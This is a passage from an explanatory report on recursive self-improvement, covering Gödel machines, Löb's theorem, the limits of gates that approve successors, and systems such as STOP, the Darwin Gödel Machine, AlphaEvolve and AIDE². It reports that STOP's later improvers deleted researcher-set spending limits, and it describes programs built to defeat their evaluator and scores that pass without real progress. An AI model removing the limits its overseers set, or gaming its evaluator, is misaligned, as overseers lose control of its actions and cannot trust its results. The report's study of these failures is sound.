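Finding the proof can still take far too long, since even a 100-bit proof technique would be out of reach for Levin search on the supercomputer. A short technique may generate a long proof, so searching for techniques is faster than listing proofs. An early improvement to the searcher would also speed up all later searches, but the machine has to find that first improvement with its original searcher.

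Schmidhuber is not worried about missing improvements that have no proof, because humans could not prove them either. This is a weak defence, since people improve most software by testing it, without proving anything. A Gödel machine could adopt testing only after proving that testing would be worthwhile.

Serious Science's lecture *Gödel Machine* presents the design as, in a sense, a formal version of Good's intelligence explosion. However, the machine maximises utility, which may not require intelligence. Schmidhuber notes that if pressing a lever as fast as possible earned the most reward, a Gödel machine might delete its proof searcher and become dumb.

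### What has been built

*Gödel Machines* contains a design and proofs, but no experiments. It ends by asking which useful theorems to supply as extra axioms, so that a practical machine need not prove them from scratch. Apparently nobody has built a complete Gödel machine that found a useful rewrite of itself by general proof search. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a self-improvement program for language models that follows the same rules, and gives a mathematical argument that the optimality guarantee also applies to it.

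When Schmidhuber wrote, automatic theorem provers needed human help with anything difficult, but they have since become much better. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes provers in which a trained model suggests the next steps of a Lean proof, while a search procedure tries them and backs up when they fail. Such a prover can find proofs that process A would never reach by listing strings.

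A proof of improvement still requires a precise statement of the improvement. For a change to a language model, that statement would have to describe the model, the people who use it and what counts as helping them, all in formal logic. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that proofs of improvement are hard to obtain when the evidence consists of noisy measurements. They replace each proof with a statistical certificate and limit the risk of error over the whole series of changes. For example, a system could allow a 2.5% risk of error for the first change, 1.25% for the second and so on, keeping the total below 5%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee is weaker than a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, relies on test results instead of proofs.

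### Strong predictors that no proof can identify

The unprovable improver in the harmless example had a provable counterpart, but Legg found a kind of ability for which none exists. He showed that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n. He also proved that, beyond some value of n, a fixed logical system cannot prove of any predictor that it has this ability.

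Suppose the system could prove that some predictor has this property for n = 1,000,000. A program could then list all proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The program would need to contain only the axioms, some code for checking proofs and the number 1,000,000, which takes about 30 bits. If the axioms and code took up 1,000 bits, the predictor's complexity would be little more than 1,000. But its complexity has to be about a million, so no such proof exists if the system proves only true statements of this kind. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable systems.

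Strong predictors exist beyond this limit, and Legg describes one in full except for a single number, h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have each printed one more bit than it has received. It then copies the next bit from the first program that matches the data. With enough data, this always works. For n = 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits. A brute-force search would eventually try the right value, but the system could not prove that the resulting predictor works.

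Adding axioms raises the limit by only about as many bits as the new axioms contain. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) extends the result to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict those rewards. He concludes that we cannot discover the most powerful learning algorithms through mathematics, and that research on very general algorithms must become mainly experimental.

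This conclusion is too strong for practical purposes. Legg himself proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large n. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore practically impossible to compute, and it is hard to see why a useful AI would have to predict them. For sequences that we could ever compute, speed is a greater obstacle than proof, because the short predictor is extremely slow. After seeing 100 bits, it would spend about 2^202 steps predicting the next one, far more than the supercomputer could have performed since the Big Bang.

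### Löb's theorem and trust in successors

Even if a searcher found a seed with a proof, the seed would still have to judge its own successors. If it required proofs from them, a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 would be an obstacle. The theorem, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it, is that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X", then it can prove X.

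The theorem follows from Gödel's result about consistency. Suppose a system T proves "if X is provable, then X", and add the assumption that X is false. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove X. But if T does not prove X, then adding "X is false" to T causes no contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. Since adding "X is false" makes T inconsistent, T proves X.

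Suppose that program A acts only after T proves an action safe, and that it could hand over to B, a faster program with the same rule. A cannot work out in advance everything B will do, so it needs a general guarantee that any action T proves safe is safe. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, treats this inability to predict a successor as a central problem for self-improving systems, whose later versions may be far more intelligent than the one that must approve them. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the guarantee for every action only if it also proves that every action is safe, including setting off a bomb. So unless T is useless, A cannot approve B, even though B follows the same rule.

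Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, call this the Löbian obstacle. They also show that a careless way around it leads to the opposite mistake, which they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose a program has to press a button one day, and any day will do. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't need to press it today. If every version trusts the next in this way, none of them ever presses the button.

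One reply is to give each successor a weaker logic than its parent's, so that the parent can prove that logic sound. But if the first program has ten axioms that can be given up, and each generation gives up one, the series ends after ten successors, so this method would be a poor basis for an intelligence explosion.

Other replies change what the program has to prove:

- *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second program think but not act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean protecting some parts of its code from change.
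- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that many standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they include sentences about themselves. It presents two alternatives that avoid Löb's theorem.
- *Working through a small tiling result* traces the problem to using a proof of fixed length to guarantee future proofs of any length. It proposes proving only that the program will check each new successor when it appears.

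Limiting the length of proofs does not automatically remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version to show that two copies of a program can cooperate. The program cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the length limit is high enough, both copies find the proof and cooperate.

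It is unclear how far the obstacle affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber says that the proof for one switch covers all the later switches it leads to. If the new program keeps the old axioms and proof searcher, a direct proof would have to show that any later switch proved useful from those axioms really is useful. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of guarantee. A proof that compares switching with not switching may avoid the problem. If switching leads to the same later changes but sooner, the machine might prove that switching is better without first proving that its axioms are sound.

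A human searcher can judge the seed using stronger axioms than the seed's own, just as people can prove Hutter's algorithm correct from outside its logical system. This helps with choosing the seed, but not with the choices the seed makes afterwards.

### Gates for self-improvement

Proof is one possible basis for accepting a successor. Moser and colleagues consider any automatic gate that takes the current program and a proposed replacement and always eventually accepts or rejects the replacement. The gate could be a set of tests, a trained reward model or an automated reviewer. They call a gate sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. It is easy to achieve soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by accepting everything.

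They prove that no gate can accept every improvement and reject every program that is no better, even when the score is as simple as possible. A program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Suppose the current program prints 0, and the replacement runs the gate on its own code, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate then either accepts a program that is no better or rejects an improvement.

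Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific program that defeats the gate by predicting its decision. They see this program as the formal counterpart of a system that learns to satisfy its evaluator instead of getting better.

Their second theorem concerns an easier task, in which a searcher receives a list of proposed programs and must return an improvement if the list contains one. The searcher may even read the code that generates the list. That code can still fill the list with copies of the current program, plus one program that runs the searcher and prints 0 if the searcher chooses that program and 1 otherwise. The searcher then either returns a program that is no better or misses the only improvement.

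This result does not rule out searching all programs for a single seed, because it depends on the proposer being able to design the list to defeat the searcher, and the list of all bit strings is fixed. If the current program scores 0, a searcher with access to the full list can return a stored program that prints 1. For a harder score, nobody may know which program to store, but the theorem does not show that finding one is impossible.

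Several obvious changes to the gate do not help:

- Suppose the gate tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs. A computer could simulate all the possible tosses and follow the majority, which would give a perfect gate without coins.
- Hiding the gate's code makes a defeating program harder to write, but the program still exists.
- A gate that changes with experience has a defeating program for every state it can be in.

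The theorems do not cover gates that consult a human, though this does not make human judgement reliable.

A perfect gate is possible if the score counts only what a program does within a fixed number of steps, and the proposer makes a fixed number of proposals within its own time limit. The gate can then run every proposal up to the limit and return the first that scores higher. The earlier trick fails because the gate needs more steps than each proposal gets, so a proposal that ran the gate would not finish in time. Moser and colleagues also proved this result and the two impossibility theorems in Lean.

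The bounded score can still be misleading. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs in which every accepted change makes the true score worse. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but just too slowly to count. Each later version solves one more task quickly and stops solving another altogether:

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved with unlimited time |
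|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five changes, and each decision is correct by the bounded score. No program in the series tries to deceive the gate. Requiring a proof of improvement in the bounded score would not help. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a longer limit, which would expose the loss in this example. Nobody yet knows how quickly such losses could build up if the proposer learned when these tests take place.

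## How guided search avoids trying every program

Unlike a programmer, a search through all bit strings treats every program of the same length alike. If a generator proposes a working program with probability q, independently each time, the search takes about 1/q trials on average. Coin tosses produce a particular 1,000-bit program with probability 2^-1000, so finding it takes about 10^301 trials. A generator built with some knowledge of what useful programs look like may need far fewer.

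### What a better generator saves

Let the 1,000-bit program consist of 200 pieces of five bits, so that each piece is one of 32 possible instructions. The generator writes one piece at a time, and gives the right piece the same probability at every position:

| Probability of the right piece | Expected trials | Equivalent length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 (coin tosses) | 10^301 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1.6 × 10^60 | 200 |
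| 90% | 1.4 billion | 30 |
| 95% | 29,000 | 15 |
| 99% | 7 or 8 | 3 |

The last column, log₂(1/q), replaces the program's length in the earlier estimates. For example, if the program runs for t steps, a version of Levin search that divides time in proportion to the generator's probabilities finds it after about t/q steps.

Running a good generator takes more computation than flipping a coin. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each piece it writes, or about 2^45 for the whole program. This adds the equivalent of 45 bits to the search, while the generator saves more than 900. Testing also takes time. At one minute per test, 29,000 trials take 20 days, while 1.4 billion take 2,700 years.

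The generator may also be bad at the parts that matter. Suppose 20 of the 200 pieces are unlike anything in its training data, and it gives each the right value with probability 1/1,000. Even if it gets the rest right, it will need about 10^60 trials. A score that rewarded each of those 20 pieces separately, as in one of Silva's examples, would reduce this to about 20,000. Practical systems therefore depend on the score as much as on the generator.

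### The No Free Lunch theorems

Yampolskiy argues that the No Free Lunch theorems make a universal search over possible minds computationally impossible, because we have no information that would reduce the size of the search. If he were right, no generator could help narrow the search.

A small example shows why the theorems hold. Suppose there are eight programs and each scores either 0 or 1, so there are 256 possible tables of scores. A searcher tests three programs and all of them score 1. Of the 256 tables, 32 agree with these results, and each untested program scores 1 in exactly half of those, so the results don't help the searcher choose which program to try next. Averaged over all 256 tables, a clever rule for choosing does no better than a random order.

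The theorems average over a vast number of scores that nobody could use. A table of scores for all 1,000-bit programs would have 2^1000 entries, and almost all such tables have no description much shorter than the full list. The score in an actual search needs a description short enough for someone to write down, such as "run these 200 tests and count the passes". Programs that share most of their code also tend to behave similarly, so the result for one is evidence about others, which would not be true if the table were filled in at random.

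We have existing software, mathematics and some knowledge of brains, so Yampolskiy's conclusion, which depends on our having no information, does not follow. The theorems show that a generator's advantage has to come from such knowledge, and that the same generator will do worse than chance on some other problems. They leave open whether we know enough to find a seed program.

### Grammars and types

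The simplest way to guide a search is to skip sequences of symbols that aren't valid programs. A grammar specifies which sequences are valid. For example, there are 4^7 = 16,384 sequences of seven symbols drawn from x, 1, + and ×. A valid formula has to start with a quantity and then alternate between operations and quantities, as in x × x + 1 × x, and only 2^7 = 128 sequences do. The grammar therefore halves the number of bits needed to specify a sequence, from 14 to seven.

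Types exclude combinations that are grammatical but do not fit together, such as the square root of a person's name. With a library of 100 instructions, there are 10 billion chains of five. If only ten instructions accept the kind of data available at each step, 100,000 chains remain. Some type systems exclude every program that runs forever. The searcher then avoids the halting problem but loses some useful programs, because no language in which every program halts can express every computation that halts.

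Grammar and type rules exclude malformed programs but don't identify good ones. A program that plays chess badly can follow the same rules as one that plays well. In proof assistants such as Lean, a type can specify exactly what a program must achieve, but writing a program of that type then includes proving that it meets the specification.

### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without any grammar or types. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) how much computing it would take to repeat this. They assumed about 10^25 neurons alive at any time, most of them in insects, and a billion years of evolution. To finish within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron needs to be. Even the lower figure is ten trillion times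 the speed of the imaginary supercomputer.

The whole run would take roughly 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. An exhaustive search using the same number of operations, one per program, could cover strings of up to about 127 to 170 bits. Mahoney put the genetic information behind the brain at ten million bits, so selection did far better than enumeration. Engineers might do better still, since natural selection's trials also went into immune systems, camouflage and everything else that helps an animal survive.

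The estimate assumes that a second attempt would succeed. Our existence is poor evidence for this, because observers exist only where evolution succeeded. If evolution produced intelligence on one suitable planet in ten billion, repeating it would take ten billion times as much computing on average, equivalent to 33 more bits.

Shulman and Bostrom consider how far evidence from other animals can correct for this selection effect. We would be here even if octopuses and crows had not separately become clever, so the fact that they did suggests that the later steps towards intelligence were not extremely unlikely. It gives little evidence about the steps that all these animals share, such as the first nervous systems, which may have needed a great deal of luck.

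### Genetic programming

Genetic programming applies the same idea to software. The computer keeps a population of programs, scores them, and makes new ones by randomly changing the best or combining parts of two. Yampolskiy notes that genetic programming usually relies on a modular language, so that altered programs still run, and that the gains shrink once the search has found the easy improvements.

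*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) observes that nobody evolves non-trivial software from scratch without human help, and concludes that the computational complexity of the problem prevents it. The criticism is fair for random changes. A useful change to a program is often a whole new line. If the line has 20 characters and the keyboard offers 100, random typing will produce it about once in 10^40 attempts, and getting only half of the line right usually doesn't help.

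The best reply is to keep the population and the selection but stop making changes at random. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model trained on code makes the changes. Such a model has learned from millions of programs and can often write the missing line within a few attempts. Because those programs came from human programmers, the search does not start from scratch, so this does not refute what Yampolskiy wrote in 2018. The reliance on human code hardly matters, however, to someone who wants a better program.

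### Wang's simulation

In genetic programming, the method of making changes usually stays the same throughout the search. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) simulated a search in which the program that proposes changes is itself changed. At each step the current program writes another. If the new program has a better score, it takes over and writes the next one.

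Wang scores a program by the expected number of steps from it to a fixed target program. In one example, program 2 writes the target with probability 3/4, so its score is 4/3. Program 3 writes one of four programs at random. On its own it would take four steps on average to write the target, but it may first write program 2, which then runs in its place, and this lowers the average to 8/3.

In the main simulation, Wang used sets of up to 2^20 programs (about a million) and started from a program that wrote each of them with equal probability. The expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of bits, which was 20 for the largest set, whereas guessing would take about a million steps for that set. All 100 runs with the largest set reached the target.

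The result is very good, but the search was very artificial. Wang's programs only wrote each other, with fixed, randomly chosen probabilities, and kept no memory of earlier attempts. Apart from the starting program, each could write between 10 and 100 others, so chains of about four programs probably connected most of the set to the target. Above all, the score already contained the distance to the target. Wang acknowledges that calculating it takes longer than checking every program to find the best one. He suggests scoring programs on design tasks with testable results, which is roughly what later systems do.

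### Language models that rewrite their own scaffolding

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) contrasts language models with earlier proposed methods that picked programs at random or listed them without regard to the goal. When a prompt describes the goal, a language model concentrates its suggestions on programs that might achieve it.

STOP starts with an improver, a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and returns the version with the highest score. It then runs the improver on the improver's own code, scoring each new improver by the average score of the solutions it produces on a set of test tasks. STOP changes only the improver's code, called the scaffold, and not the language model, so Zelikman and colleagues do not consider it full recursive self-improvement.

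Average performance rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver, developed on a puzzle about hidden patterns in noisy bits, also did better than the original on five other tasks. On one of these, random logic problems, the score rose from 21% to 75%. In an early sign of trouble, later versions of the improver deleted the spending limits that the researchers had written into its prompt. The models are now long out of date, but the design is still used.

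### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with programming tests. The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent examines its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. It can change its tools, prompts and way of working, but not the model or the rules for choosing which agents to develop further.

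Each new agent first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents attempt 200 in total. The system also keeps agents that score lower than their parents, because they may lead to better ones. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the figure rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred considerable fees for the language model. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the search. With it, the original agent solved 19% of the tasks and the best one 59.5%. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. This suggests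 that the later agents were better at making improvements as well as solving tasks.

The design assumes that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself. This is plausible for programming, but an agent that got better at poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by the performance of its descendants.

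In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improver editable. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot change the hand-written procedure for deciding what an agent should improve. A hyperagent is a single program containing the code for doing tasks and the code for making changes, and it can rewrite either. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rules for choosing parents remain fixed.

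In five runs of 100 rounds each, hyperagents learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Their median score on new papers rose from 0 to 71%, though the first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, and the difference was not statistically significant. On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

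A better test of recursive self-improvement is whether the evolved code for making changes, the improver, works on a new task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved it to the grading of mathematics olympiad solutions, where it had 50 rounds to develop better agents without changing itself. The original improver achieved a median gain of zero, while the evolved one achieved a substantial gain, almost all of which came from the improver rather than the task-solving code transferred with it. The experiment shows a gain in the ability to improve agents, but it covers only one transfer, and the researchers state that they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

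### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, improves programs other than itself. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system in which a language model makes the changes. The user supplies a first program, usually a naive one, and an evaluator that scores each new version, so the user decides what counts as better.

AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that freed 0.7% of computing power in Google's data centres, according to The Decoder's *AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's new AI system that autonomously creates better algorithms*. It also cut the training time of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some optimisations that used to take engineers weeks now take a few days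 of automatic experiments.

Guided search shifts some of the searching to the people who write the evaluators, who must work out exactly what to look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists who use AlphaEvolve, reports that the participants spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions.

### AIDE²

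AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies a similar search to agents that do AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code and keeps a new version only if its solutions score higher on data that the inner agent never sees. The language models and the rule for accepting rewrites do not change.

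Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 rewrites, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that the search had not used, one of them in weather forecasting. Another held-out test measured how often agents wrote code that did well on a speed test but was no faster in real use. That rate fell from 55% to 32%, although the search had not selected for this.

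However, the engineers' agent wrote all 99 rewrites in this run. Each accepted version became the code it edited next, so the run did not test whether a better research agent is also better at improving research agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They took the best agent from the first half of the run and compared it with the engineers' agent at improving the same starting code. After three runs of 50 steps each, the average scores were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. They consider the result inconclusive, and more runs would have been too expensive.

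### What the benchmarks let through

All these systems accept a change because of a score, without any proof that it is an improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate how easily noise can pass for progress. Suppose a system tests its original program and 99 rewrites, none of which is any better or worse. The scores differ only by luck, and the system accepts every new record. The second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is

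1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

The reported gain would be about 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. If the standard deviation is two percentage points, the system will appear to have improved by five points.

AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run, and two and four in two repeats, an average of 4.3. Noise can also cause acceptances, so this count alone is not evidence of progress. It is not evidence of failure either, because real rewrites are often worse than the current version, which reduces the number that would be accepted through noise alone. Scores on benchmarks outside the search are much better evidence, since lucky selection would not have raised them. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a single false acceptance caused by noise can derail the rest of the search.

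New test tasks do not help if the scoring still has the same flaw. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the accuracy of those answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task.

Showing that a system has become better at improving is even harder. Suppose any improver gains 0.1 points when it starts from program A and 0.8 when it starts from program B. If an early improver works on A and a later one on B, the later one will look eight times as good, even though the two are equally good at improving programs. A fair test gives both the same starting program and the same budget, as the ignition test did.

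Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, found in a search for papers on recursive self-improvement, that apply the term to their own systems. Only 60% tested the final system on tasks not used in selection, and only 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, four made a fair comparison. The percentages are approximate because an AI assistant did the first round of classification and made a fair number of mistakes, but a sample checked by people showed the same pattern.

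Sometimes a much simpler method works as well. *Dalek* (2026) cites a comparison in which automatically rewriting an agent's scaffold did not consistently beat giving the original agent the same budget for more attempts or longer reasoning.

Search and proof can still work together when the goal is specified precisely enough, though nobody has such a specification for a better research agent. In November 2026, for example, Google researchers used teams of Gemini 4 agents to look for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports that the agents wrote both the programs and proofs that they worked, and Lean checked that each program did its job within the stated resources. The largest reduction was by a factor of 290, for a routine that calculates arcsines. According to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini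 Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*, the researchers could not test the programs by running them, because the circuits are too demanding for existing quantum processors or for simulation on ordinary computers.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

People who agree about this evidence may still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because they define the term differently. In a 2026 note, two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, compare the definitions in use. Some people count any feedback in which the abilities of AI models help to develop better ones. Others require the process to be fully autonomous, or the feedback to be strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires a sequence of systems in which each helps to produce the next, and in which further improvements keep getting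 easier to make, or larger for the same resources.

| Definition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to AI development | Clear, since AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training |
| Continuing gains in the ability to improve | Partial, from one transfer of evolved hyperagents and an inconclusive ignition test |
| Fully autonomous improvement | Not shown by these systems, for which people chose the models, tasks and scores |
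| Faster-than-exponential growth | Not established, but METR's researchers cannot rule out a substantial acceleration |

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers increasingly specify the goal and leave the method to the model.

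The share of code does not measure research speed. If writing code used to take 30% of a project's time and now takes none, the project finishes in 70% of the time, or about 1.4 times as fast. The effect could be smaller if people spend the saved time checking the code, or larger if faster coding makes new kinds of experiment possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a growing role for AI in research does not by itself show sustained recursive improvement.

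METR's researchers avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is. If a 10% increase in research speed leads to better models, which add another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total approaches 20% and the acceleration dies out. If each gain led to another at least as large, the acceleration would continue until something else ran short. They consider the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of their calculation.

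*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes that self-revision levels off if the set of changes a system can reach stays fixed, and that it can keep accelerating only if that set keeps growing. An agent that rewrites its scaffold around a frozen model may therefore run out of improvements, a limit that a laboratory may avoid if it also trains new models.

The acceleration could also fade because data, computing power or experiments run short, or because gains in research ability do not carry over to other abilities. METR's researchers do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming. They write that the laboratories have released a lot of useful data over the previous six months but could release much more, and the paper behind their note lists the figures they would like to see.
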